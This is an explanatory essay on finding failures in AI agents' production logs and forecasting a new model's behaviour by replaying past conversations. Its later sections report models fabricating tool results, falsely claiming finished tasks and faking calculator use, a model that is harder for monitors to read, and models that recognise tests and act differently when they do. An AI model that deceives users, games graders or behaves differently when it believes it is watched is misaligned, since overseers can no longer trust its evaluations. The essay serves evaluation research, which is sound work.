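TraceDance, their system for building test cases from traces, therefore searches in two stages. A strong language model first turns the developer's description of a behaviour into a small program, which the researchers call an anchor. The program runs without a language model and scans traces for signs such as a tool error, a particular argument, or two events in a certain order. A cheaper model then reads the traces it flags and confirms or rejects each one. For the voucher mistake, the anchor could look for an order paid for in two ways followed by a single payment of the full amount.

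On average, a successful request took about 128,000 session scans, counting repeats, and used 25 million tokens. The scans produced 706 candidates and eventually 40 test cases. The researchers compared three search methods on three behaviours, giving each method 10 million tokens. TraceDance found an average of 57 sessions with the behaviour, against 37 for a keyword search followed by the same confirmation step and 17 for a model reading sessions directly. Two people independently checked 100 of the finished test cases, and in 84 of them both judged that the original agent had shown the behaviour.

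These figures don't measure what share of all occurrences TraceDance found, and a badly written anchor can make a common behaviour look rare. In one request, the researchers wanted cases in which an agent installed and used a software package but didn't add it to the project's list of required packages. The first anchor mistakenly required the agent to edit that list later, so it matched only agents that eventually corrected the omission, in three sessions. After a reviewing model found the error, the revised anchor matched 32 sessions.

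TraceDance can find a silent failure if it leaves a pattern that a program can detect. Min and colleagues exclude behaviours that someone could recognise only by reading every session. A developer also has to describe the behaviour first, so developers can't rely on the system to reveal a problem nobody has thought of.

Insights Generator, built by Manglik and colleagues at Scale AI, starts from an open question, such as why an agent's runs fail. Language models called "scouts" read a sample of traces and propose hypotheses. Other models, called "investigators", each test one hypothesis against every trace in the collection, for example by comparing successful runs with failed ones. A coordinating model decides when to send out more scouts or investigators and writes the final report, which gives the frequency of each confirmed pattern and cites the traces that show it.

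To test whether such reports are useful, the researchers gave them to experts trying to improve an agent's scaffold, the prompts and code around its model. Experts with reports from Insights Generator raised the agent's performance by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for those with reports from the best alternative system. In comparisons judged by a language model on two benchmarks, Insights Generator's reports won 76% of the time on average, against 61% for the runner-up. Their advantage came from deeper explanations and evidence, since they covered about as many of the known problems as competing systems' reports did.

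All these results come from benchmark runs, where failures are common and each run has a known outcome. In a production log, a scout that reads 200 traces would have about a 1% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 20,000 sessions, and the investigators can't test a hypothesis that no scout proposes. A team could use Insights Generator to discover fairly common problems and TraceDance to find more cases of a rare problem that the team can describe, but neither is likely to find a problem that is both rare and unsuspected.

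## How much of an agent's behaviour the log never shows

Even if the shop kept every trace and recognised every failure, its log would leave out much of what a new version might do. The traces come from the refund agent already in service, with the tools it had and the customers it served. A candidate model that makes different choices will face situations the old agent never did.

### Choices the earlier agent never made

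The old agent might pay as soon as it has checked the policy, while the candidate first asks whether the customer would rather have a replacement. Some customers will accept, some will ask how long it takes, and some will be annoyed. The log contains none of these replies, because the old agent never asked the question. It also cannot show how the candidate would use a tool that the old agent lacked.

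If the old agent had offered replacements in 1% of its sessions, testers could give those sessions extra weight to match how often the candidate would make the offer. The result would be imprecise because it would rest on few sessions. Without any such sessions, testers cannot use this method. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) proposes a way to check from a company's existing records which parts of a workflow an agent could safely take over. It mathematically splits the agent's future behaviour into a part that overlaps with the records and a part about which the records hold no information.

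Customers also adapt to an agent. If people learned that the old agent couldn't handle gift returns, they probably stopped asking it, so these requests will be less common in the log than they would be with a more capable agent.

### How quickly the paths multiply

If the refund agent makes four calls and can choose any of its four tools each time, there are 4^4, or 256, possible sequences. With ten tools and ten calls, there are 10 billion. If each call can also succeed, fail or time out, it has 30 possible results, and ten calls give 30^10, or about 590 trillion, sequences. These totals exclude differences in what the customer writes and in the amounts and addresses the agent passes to its tools.

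At 50,000 sessions a day, the shop collects about 18 million traces a year. Even if no two were alike, they would cover less than 0.2% of the 10 billion sequences. Most sequences make no sense. An agent is unlikely to send ten confirmation emails in a row, for example. But testers can't tell from the log which of the missing sequences are sensible but rare.

### Support and blind mass

The support of a situation is the number of examples of it in the log. Actions have support too, namely the number of times the agent took that action in that situation. If a team decides how many examples it needs, it can calculate the blind mass, the share of use that falls in situations or decisions with fewer examples than that. Where situation s makes up a share p(s) of use and appears N(s) times in the log, the blind mass at threshold τ is:

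B(τ) = the sum of p(s) over all situations with N(s) < τ

To calculate the blind mass for decisions, the team uses pairs of a situation and an action in place of s. A log of 10,000 refund sessions might look like this:

| Situation | What the agent did | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by card | Refunded the card | 9,400 |
| Paid by card and voucher | Refunded everything to the card | 430 |
| Paid by card and voucher | Split the refund correctly | 70 |
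| Received as a gift | Refunded the buyer | 60 |
| Paid in two currencies | Refunded in one of them | 40 |

With a threshold of 100, only gifts and two-currency orders have too little support, so the blind mass for situations is 1%. The blind mass for decisions is 1.7%, because it also includes the 70 sessions in which the agent split a refund.

Blind mass depends on the agent as well as the log. A candidate that always split refunds correctly would make that decision in 5% of sessions, but the log has only 70 examples of it, which would bring the candidate's blind mass for decisions to 6%. The log therefore holds less evidence about the candidate than about the old agent, even though the candidate is better.

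### A purchasing log with 1.6 million events

Pal and Bhattacharya calculated blind mass for a multinational company's publicly available purchasing records. The records cover 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. Each event is one of 42 activities, such as recording the receipt of goods. People and conventional software did this work, not an AI agent.

The simplest description of a situation, or state, is the most recent activity, which gives 42 states. The most detailed one gives 668 states by adding the type of item, whether checking the invoice depends on a goods receipt, the value of the order, and whether a person or a computer system acted.

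| Description of the state | States | Distinct decisions in the log | Blind mass for decisions, threshold 200 | Threshold 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity only | 42 | 498 | 0.0077 | 0.0324 |
| Adding item type and receipt rule | 190 | 1,217 | 0.0194 | 0.0681 |
| Adding value and who acted | 668 | 3,262 | 0.0462 | 0.1253 |

With 668 states, the blind mass for decisions is 0.0165 at a threshold of 50 and 0.1253 at a threshold of 1,000. Both figures use the same description, so the rise comes entirely from the higher threshold, although the paper's abstract presents it as a result of refining the description from 42 states to 668. With the threshold fixed at 1,000, that refinement does raise the blind mass almost fourfold, from 0.0324 to 0.1253, as the last column of the table shows.

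A team can choose its threshold by deciding what failure rate it needs to rule out. By the rule of three, 50 examples without a failure put an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate, and 1,000 put it at 0.3%. At the higher threshold, the blind mass of 0.1253 means that about 168,000 of the 1.34 million recorded steps were decisions with too few examples to rule out a 0.3% failure rate, even if none of those examples failed. If an agent were perfect on all the other decisions, its overall accuracy could be anywhere between 87% and 100%.

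Weak spots also add up over the steps of a case. Pal and Bhattacharya tried a rule under which an agent hands a step to a person if the state has little support, involves too much money or has too many plausible next steps. At one setting, the agent could take 72% of steps by itself but complete only 50% of cases without a handoff. At a stricter setting, the figures were 53% and 7%.

The researchers then built a simulated agent from the first 80% of cases and ran it on the remaining 20%. The agent took the step that had been most common in each state, unless the rule required a handover. At the setting that allowed 72% of steps, it was right on 63.7% of the steps it took, close to the 67.5% predicted from the earlier cases. It completed 16.1% of cases without a handover or a wrong step.

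This test counts the next step in the log as the right one, so an agent would gain a point for copying a clerk's mistake and lose a point for avoiding it. On the shop's log, the same test would penalise a candidate for returning $20 to the voucher. After a mismatch, the test continues from what the company did, so the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own choice. The close match between predicted and measured accuracy is good evidence that the company's habits changed little over time, but almost no evidence of how an agent would cope in situations of its own making. Pal and Bhattacharya accept that the test can't replace evaluating a deployed system.

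### Estimating what has never appeared

Pal and Bhattacharya calculated each decision's share of use from the log, so a decision that never appears there has a share of zero. Estimating the missing mass, the probability that the next trace shows a kind of behaviour not yet seen, requires a different method.

A tester can label each trace with its pattern, such as the sequence of tool calls and their results, then take one trace out of the log and check whether its pattern appears among the others. If it doesn't, that trace would have been new to anyone who had seen only the rest. When the tester repeats this for all n traces, the new ones are exactly those whose pattern occurs once in the log. If f1 patterns occur once, the share of traces that would have been new is f1/n, which is the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass.

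Algebra gives the same result. A pattern with probability p appears exactly once in n traces with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Summing this over all patterns gives the expected value of f1, and dividing by n gives the sum of p × (1 − p)^(n−1). A pattern is absent from n − 1 traces with probability (1 − p)^(n−1), and when absent it adds p to the missing mass, so this sum is the expected missing mass after n − 1 traces. On average, the estimate is therefore exactly right for a log one trace shorter and slightly too high for the full log.

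To estimate how many patterns are missing, the statistician Anne Chao used f1 together with f2, the number of patterns seen exactly twice. Imagine K rare patterns, each of which appears λ times on average in a log of this size. By the Poisson distribution, about K × e^(−λ) of them will not appear at all, K × λ × e^(−λ) will appear once, and K × λ² × e^(−λ) / 2 will appear twice. Squaring the number that appear once and dividing by double the number that appear twice gives K × e^(−λ), the number that don't appear:

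unseen patterns ≥ f1² / (2 × f2)

The two sides are equal if all the rare patterns are equally common. If some are much rarer than others, the true number is larger, so the formula gives a lower bound.

If a log of 5,000 traces contains 140 patterns that appear once and 60 that appear twice, the estimated missing mass is 140/5,000, or 2.8%, so about one new trace in 36 should follow a pattern absent from the log. Chao's formula gives a minimum of 140² / 120, or about 163, unseen patterns. If there are exactly 163, each has an average probability of about 1 in 5,800. At the shop's volume, each would occur eight or nine times a day on average, and together they would account for 1,400 sessions a day.

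The 2.8% estimate has a 95% range of about 2.2% to 3.4%, based on a standard large-sample approximation that puts the variance of the error at (f1 × (1 − f1/n) + 2 × f2) / n². A guarantee that holds for any distribution of patterns is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states one by McAllester and Ortiz, which for 5,000 traces puts the estimate within 7.2 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence.

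Both estimates are less reliable in small samples. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) discusses 15 answers from a language model to one question. The answers had six different meanings, of which three appeared once and two appeared twice, so the estimated missing mass is 3/15, or 20%. If two of the three single answers had shared a meaning, the estimate would have been 1/15, or 7%. Chao's formula gives a lower bound of about two unseen meanings for the original sample, far below the 21 that the paper assumes in its example, each with a probability of 1%.

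Neither estimate identifies the missing patterns or shows whether they are harmful. The 163 could all be harmless variations in the order of two database searches, or one of them could be the double payment. The estimates also don't cover failures in the log that nobody has recognised. The voucher mistake raises no error, so a trace of it would count as an example of the most familiar pattern.

### From butterflies to software bugs

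Ecologists use these formulas to estimate how many species they have yet to find. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied them to software testing, particularly fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs other software on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. Each input corresponds to a captured animal, and the path it takes through the code corresponds to the animal's species.

Böhme fuzzed an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, giving a missing mass of 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million. A tester who has found no bugs can treat the missing mass as an upper limit on the residual risk, the probability that the next input reveals a bug, because an input that triggers an undiscovered bug also shows unseen behaviour.

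Böhme's figures also give reason for caution about Chao's bound. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 70 of which had occurred twice, so the formula implied at least 1,427 more. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found only 448 more, and the estimated total had fallen from about 6,370 to 5,408. A likely reason is that the formulas assume each path's probability stays fixed, while this fuzzer changes its behaviour by keeping inputs that reach new paths and altering them further.

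Such results apply only to inputs the fuzzer can produce. Böhme compares this to a net that doesn't catch species smaller than its mesh. A production log has a similar limit, because the old agent and its customers produced every trace. The 2.8% in the example is the probability that the old agent's next trace is new. That probability could be far higher for the candidate, and to estimate it, the team would have to run the candidate and count the patterns in the resulting traces.

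One run of a program can also reach thousands of pieces of code, some of them reachable only through others. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an imaginary example in which the hundredth run enters a long branch of code for the first time, and the number of pieces seen only once (f1) jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing f1 by the number of runs (n) gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. When each run reaches many pieces, f1/n estimates the average number of new pieces in the next run, which can be far higher than the probability of finding any.

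Their correction, taken from work by Ma and Chao, counts the runs that contain at least one piece seen nowhere else. The example has three such runs, so the estimate is 0.03. The correction also suits agent traces if a team treats each tool call as a separate observation, because a single odd session may contain a dozen calls never seen before.

To compare the two methods, Lee and Böhme repeatedly fuzzed eight programs for 24 hours, using a fuzzer that didn't learn, and then counted how often further runs reached new code. For the database engine SQLite, the ordinary estimate was off by 8.5 times the true probability on average, and the corrected one by 14% of it. For libpng, an image library, the error fell only from 1.6 to 1.1 times the true probability. Across the eight programs, the median error of the corrected estimate was about a fifth of the ordinary one's. The probability of reaching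 new code in SQLite fell to 1 in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. A tester who wanted to stop at that point would have stopped after 7 minutes with the corrected estimate and after almost 6 hours with the ordinary one.

New code seldom contains a bug, so even the corrected estimate greatly overstates the residual risk. On four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find, the corrected estimate's average error was 39 to 348 times the true risk, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for the ordinary estimate. A team can take reassurance from a low value of such a loose upper limit, but a high value is weak evidence that serious failures remain.

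*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this looseness by counting only failures. It estimates the probability that an agent's next trace contains a failure different from any found so far. The team decides which failures count as different, for example those that its existing fixes wouldn't prevent. If the 5,000 traces contained 12 failure modes, five of which had occurred only once, the ordinary Good-Turing estimate would be 5/5,000, or 0.1%. A harmless new pattern would no longer raise the estimate.

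A team that checks the estimate after every batch and stops when it looks low is likely to stop after a lucky run. Li and colleagues also address this problem. Their method resembles a series of bets that the next trace will not contain a new kind of failure. They set the odds so that a gambler can't expect to profit if the probability of a new kind of failure is above a chosen level. If the winnings grow large anyway, the probability is almost certainly below that level, however many times the team has checked. On a set of real coding-agent traces, the method gave a tighter upper bound on this probability than a standard Good-Turing bound meant for a single check.

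The method needs a judge that can recognise a failure and tell whether it is new. The researchers extended it to cheaper, less reliable judges whose verdicts people check on some traces, and to tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use in a known way.

### A Good-Turing measure without the unseen part

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) presents a Good-Turing estimate of how much of a system's use falls in states with too few examples. The paper applies it to wearable sensors that recognise activities such as walking and falling, and to 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis code. In both cases, about 95% of use fell in states with fewer than five examples.

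The paper gives f1/n as the estimate for a threshold of 1, where only unseen states count. But its results come from a different calculation, which sets each state's probability equal to its frequency in the data. A state that never appeared gets a probability of zero, so at a threshold of 1 this calculation gives a blind mass of zero, however small the sample.

It is possible to calculate what Good-Turing would have given. As Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain, the method also estimates the combined probability of all patterns seen exactly k times, as (k + 1) × f(k+1) / n, where f(k+1) is the number of patterns seen k + 1 times. Adding up these estimates for every k below the threshold gives a blind mass that includes the unseen part. For the log with 5,000 traces, the two calculations give:

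| Threshold | Blind mass from log frequencies | Blind mass from Good-Turing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 5.2% |

The calculation from frequencies gives the Good-Turing answer for the threshold one lower. For a threshold of 2, for example, it gives the Good-Turing answer for a threshold of 1. The difference matters most at low thresholds. In the hospital data, a blind mass of 0.949 corresponds to 261 of the 275 admissions. The other 14 can include at most one diagnosis code with exactly five admissions, so Good-Turing would add at most 1.8 percentage points. The figure of 95% is therefore about right for that data, but the calculation can't determine how much of it comes from unseen states.

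The agreement between hospitals and wearable sensors is weaker evidence than it looks for Pal and colleagues' view that many machine learning systems have a similar problem. For this comparison, they divided the sensor data into finer categories than they used elsewhere, which raises the blind mass. The hospital sample was also tiny for the number of possible diagnosis codes. With other categories or more admissions, the two figures could easily have been far apart.

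The purchasing study has the same omission, but it is minor. The log contains 3,262 distinct decisions, so at most 3,262 occurred exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next decision is new is at most 3,262 in 1.34 million, or about 0.24%. The company's own staff and software would therefore rarely make a decision that isn't in the log, though an agent with different habits might do so often.

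### What counts as a pattern

The answers also depend on what a team chooses to count. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues, 2025) uses the species formulas to decide how much of a stream of business events to analyse at a time. A species can be a single step, a pair of consecutive steps or a whole trace. The table applies the simple formulas to one of the paper's examples, the sequence A, B, A, C, B, D, A, C, E.

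| What counts as a pattern | Observations | Seen once | Seen twice | Missing mass | Unseen patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 9 | 2 | 2 | 22% | At least 1 |
| Pair of consecutive steps | 8 | 6 | 1 | 75% | At least 18 |
| Whole trace | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | No useful estimate |

Nine steps are too few for a reliable estimate, and steps in one trace aren't independent, but large logs show the same tendency. Pal and colleagues took sensor data with 14 activities and added six ranges of body tilt, which gave 44 states. Adding three levels of movement raised the count to 78, out of a possible 252. The amount of data stayed the same, so each state had fewer examples on average.

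If categories are too fine, trivial differences are counted as new patterns. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that treating paraphrases as separate items increases the number seen once and therefore the estimated missing mass. If 80 of the 140 patterns seen once in the refund log were rewordings of common requests, merging them with those requests would cut that estimate from 2.8% to 1.2% and Chao's bound from 163 to 30. Recording errors also inflate the estimates. Imenkamp and colleagues point out that a garbled event may never recur, so the estimated number of unseen patterns can stay too high indefinitely, although the effect on the missing mass fades as the log grows.

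Categories that are too coarse hide differences that matter. If the shop labels traces only by the order of tool calls, it will never see split payments as a separate pattern. A sensible rule is to separate two situations when the agent ought to act differently in them. Under this rule, the shop would separate traces by payment method but not by the customer's choice of greeting. The rule doesn't help with distinctions that nobody has thought of.

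### Whose sessions they are

Like the rule of three, the Good-Turing estimate assumes independent sessions, so repeated sessions by one customer can make a log look more complete than it is. If a customer returns five items and phrases each request in the same unusual way, the pattern appears five times and no longer counts towards f1, even though only one customer produced it.

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) discusses the same difficulty with butterflies. Members of a species tend to gather in one place, so a collector should treat each day's catch, rather than each butterfly, as an independent observation. For the refund agent, the equivalent is to group sessions by customer and count the customers who show at least one pattern that no other customer shows.

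Suppose the 5,000 traces came from 500 customers with ten sessions each, and 190 of those customers had at least one pattern that no other customer had. The chance that the next customer shows a new pattern within ten sessions is then about 190/500, or 38%. Treating the sessions as independent, each with a 2.8% chance of a new pattern, would give only 25%.

The team can also estimate how much it would learn by waiting for more traces. Böhme's formula predicts that adding another 5,000 traces to the original 5,000 would reveal about 94 new patterns and reduce the missing mass to about 1.2%. The prediction treats Chao's lower bound as the true number of unseen patterns, so it is too optimistic if many of them are extremely rare. Ecologists usually avoid predicting beyond a doubling of the sample. The prediction also assumes that the new traces come from the same agent and a similar mix of customers,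 which will no longer be true once the shop releases the candidate.

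## Replaying past conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation can provide some of the missing evidence by putting the candidate model into situations recorded in the log. Williams and colleagues published a detailed account in June 2026, with results from four releases of the models behind ChatGPT. Three of the researchers had described an earlier version of the method in December 2025, in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. The 2026 study uses slightly refined versions of that paper's categories of misaligned behaviour.

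### From an old conversation to a forecast

The team first picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the model already in service. For each one, it keeps only the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message.

The candidate then writes the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the one real users have. In the refund example, the customer reports the broken kettle and the candidate takes over, without seeing what the old agent did. The simulation stops after that one response. Williams and colleagues tried continuing for several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. An agent's single response can include many tool calls, so the team could still inspect all four steps of the refund. But if the candidate offers a replacement kettle, the team won't learn how the customer would have answered.

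Next, an automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the team's list. The team adds any it finds, settles on a grading prompt for each item, and counts the responses that show each kind. If 40 of 10,000 replayed requests lead the candidate to send the whole refund to one card, the forecast rate is 0.4%.

After release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compares the results with the forecast. Few safety tests get checked this way. The check can miss grader errors, though, because the same graders produce both numbers. If a grader misses half of all failures, the forecast and the measured rate will agree even though both are half the true rate.

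### Forecasts for ChatGPT

After the exclusions described earlier, the study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, 11 of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier model in the same series, graded the responses.

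Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The simplest was that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. The other used Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already runs before releases, made up of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The test covers nine of the disallowed-content categories.

Across three successive releases, those nine categories gave 27 changes to predict. The real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them, and simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of those 13, compared with 7 for Challenging Prompts. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, which is about what guessing would achieve.

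Simulation's 12-to-7 lead over the Challenging Prompts test is less solid than it looks. Three of the 13 large changes concern extremist content, which the Challenging Prompts test never detected in any of the models. The test therefore predicted no change in all three cases, which the researchers counted as wrong. Simulation got all three right, but on very little evidence. For GPT-5.4, for example, it forecast a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, a difference of about one response in a simulation of 200,000. Without the extremism cases, simulation got 9 out of 10 right and the Challenging Prompts test got 7. Also, only 4 of the 13 large changes involve GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcome.

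Simulation also gives an actual rate. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses, were:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
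| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The rate for tool results tripled between the two models, and simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. Across all 60 forecasts for the three releases, most fell within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and adds that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

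Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. Most of that correlation arises because the categories differ so much, since every model fabricates facts far more often than it praises extremists. On the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 when the forecast comes from simulation and 0.87 when it reuses GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both methods.

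### No overall gain over last time's rates

Before seeing the outcome, the researchers committed to a formal test of whether simulation would predict more accurately than the previous model's rates. They scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and the test found no evidence that it was more accurate (p = 0.66).

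That average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Leaving out fabricated facts would have put simulation ahead, while leaving out misstated tool results would have put it much further behind. So the result is weak evidence that simulation is worse than the old rates, and it doesn't show that simulation is better.

Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes the old rates hard to improve on as predictions. Simulation had a smaller error than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. A team can't choose to simulate only the rates that are about to change, because it finds out which ones those are only after release. Splitting the categories this way also favours simulation in the first group, because the old rate is by definition wrong there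 by a factor of at least 1.5.

The simulation is still worth running. A team deciding whether to release a model mainly wants to know which behaviours are about to get worse, and it can never learn that from a forecast that nothing will change.

Simulation scored better than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories. To test the average difference, the researchers recalculated it for all 512 possible combinations of signs on the nine category differences. In 24 of these, the average favoured simulation at least as strongly as the real one did, so p = 24/512, or 0.047. But they say this result should not count as confirmatory, because of how they arrived at it.

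They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and these gave p = 0.13. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, which gave p = 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, they found a mistake in their calculation of the Challenging Prompts forecasts. Correcting it improved the rival method's results and raised p to 0.047. They also found that they had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made simulation look better in the comparison with the old rates.

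Challenging Prompts was also a fairly weak baseline for predicting rates. The test produces a score on difficult prompts, not a rate in ordinary use, so the researchers had to convert its scores into rates. For each category, they fitted a line to the scores and real rates of three earlier models, and a line based on so few points can easily be inaccurate.

### Why the calculator forecast was so far off

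The method's best and worst results both involved the fake searches known as calculator hacking. The audit would have exposed them before the release of GPT-5.1, but for GPT-5.4 Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2. At the shop's volume, that means about 18 cases a day instead of less than one. The forecast implied that the behaviour had almost disappeared since GPT-5.2, but it had tripled.

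An error like this can arise because the replay environment differs from the real one, or because users are now having different conversations. To separate the two causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on prefixes from its own conversations. Any gap between that run and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the environment, since the model and the traffic are the same. The gap between the two simulations comes from the change in traffic.

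The two errors multiply. Suppose a simulation on old traffic gives 10 cases per 100,000, one on new traffic gives 15, and the real rate is 30. The change in traffic accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 2, so the total error is a factor of 3. If the environment error had been in the opposite direction, the two would have partly cancelled, and the forecast's apparent accuracy would have hidden part of each error.

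For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the responses with different software from the live service, which they say they have since fixed. OpenAI treats the finding as good news, because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. That view is reasonable for successive versions of one chat product, but it may not hold when a company changes what the product does, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying their results to such changes.

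A team can check its environment before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with the log. This can reveal that the simulation is inaccurate, but it is an unreliable way to correct the new model's forecast. OpenAI's simulation put GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 37.6 per 100,000, when the real rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same proportion would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. For sexual content, the same method would have lowered the forecast from 92 to 81, further from the real rate of 110.

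### Replaying an agent that uses tools

Suppose the shop replays the kettle conversation a month later. The candidate calls the order system, which now shows that the customer has already had a refund, so the candidate doesn't issue another. That might be the right response to the current database, but the team can't learn from it how the candidate would have handled the original request. If the candidate does issue a refund, a live payment tool will send the customer another $60.

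The same problem is larger for coding agents, because they read and change files, run programs and contact other systems. Rebuilding the exact state of all those systems is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on the live ones could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's answer is to have another language model play the part of the tools. When the candidate makes a call, this tool simulator writes the reply that the real tool would plausibly have given. Williams and colleagues tested the idea on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used Codex with GPT-5.4. They replayed the sessions with GPT-5.5, which was then unreleased, and gave the simulator four aids:

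- The original session, so that an identical call can get an identical reply and a similar call a plausible variation on it.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can actually run commands that don't need outside systems.
- A searchable collection of tool calls and replies from other sessions, to show what each tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that it can look up what a request would probably have returned.

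The simulator can also use the original session to reproduce temporary faults, such as a lost connection. These faults matter because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the same prefix with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid appeared to help on its own, and the benefits seemed to add up.

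GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the difference, even after the researchers spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the model trying to detect it. A stronger model might notice things that GPT-5.4 missed.

When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. This is encouraging, but it is the easiest case, because a model tends to repeat its own choices and the simulator can often copy its replies from the original session. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path. That is when a team most needs the simulation to be accurate. The researchers give forecasts for GPT-5.5 in coding work but no later measurements to check them against.

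OpenAI has continued to use the method. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, it found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more trustworthy than forecasting a rate, since a flaw in the environment will often affect both models. However, OpenAI also reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect misbehaviour by reading its reasoning and actions. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

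### Whether the model can tell it is in a test

Models sometimes recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Replay should reduce it, because a real person wrote the messages for a real purpose. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by comparing real conversations, replayed ones and six groups of conventional tests.

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
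|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classed the session as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning stated that this was a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The conventional tests were recognizable as tests mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

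These figures are strong evidence for chat with GPT-5.2 but weaker evidence for agents, because a simulated tool can make mistakes that a real one wouldn't. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) acknowledges that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal a replay as artificial, and that models are getting better at spotting them. Newer models also seem to think about being tested more often. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that in its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

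According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved on a test of whether an agent respects warnings with how they behaved in similar situations from real Codex use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it knows it is being watched.

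The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, and success varied greatly with what they thought the test was for. Runs in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. The rate was 22.8% when the model instead thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material it was reading, in which case ignoring a warning looks like the right answer. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models is a small sample. But a team evidently can't assume that the measured failure rate is too low just because its candidate model spotted the test.

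In the real Codex sessions, the models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases. Even a perfect replay of those sessions would show the same evaluation awareness, so the sensible target for a replay is the rate in real use rather than zero.

### Public conversations as a substitute

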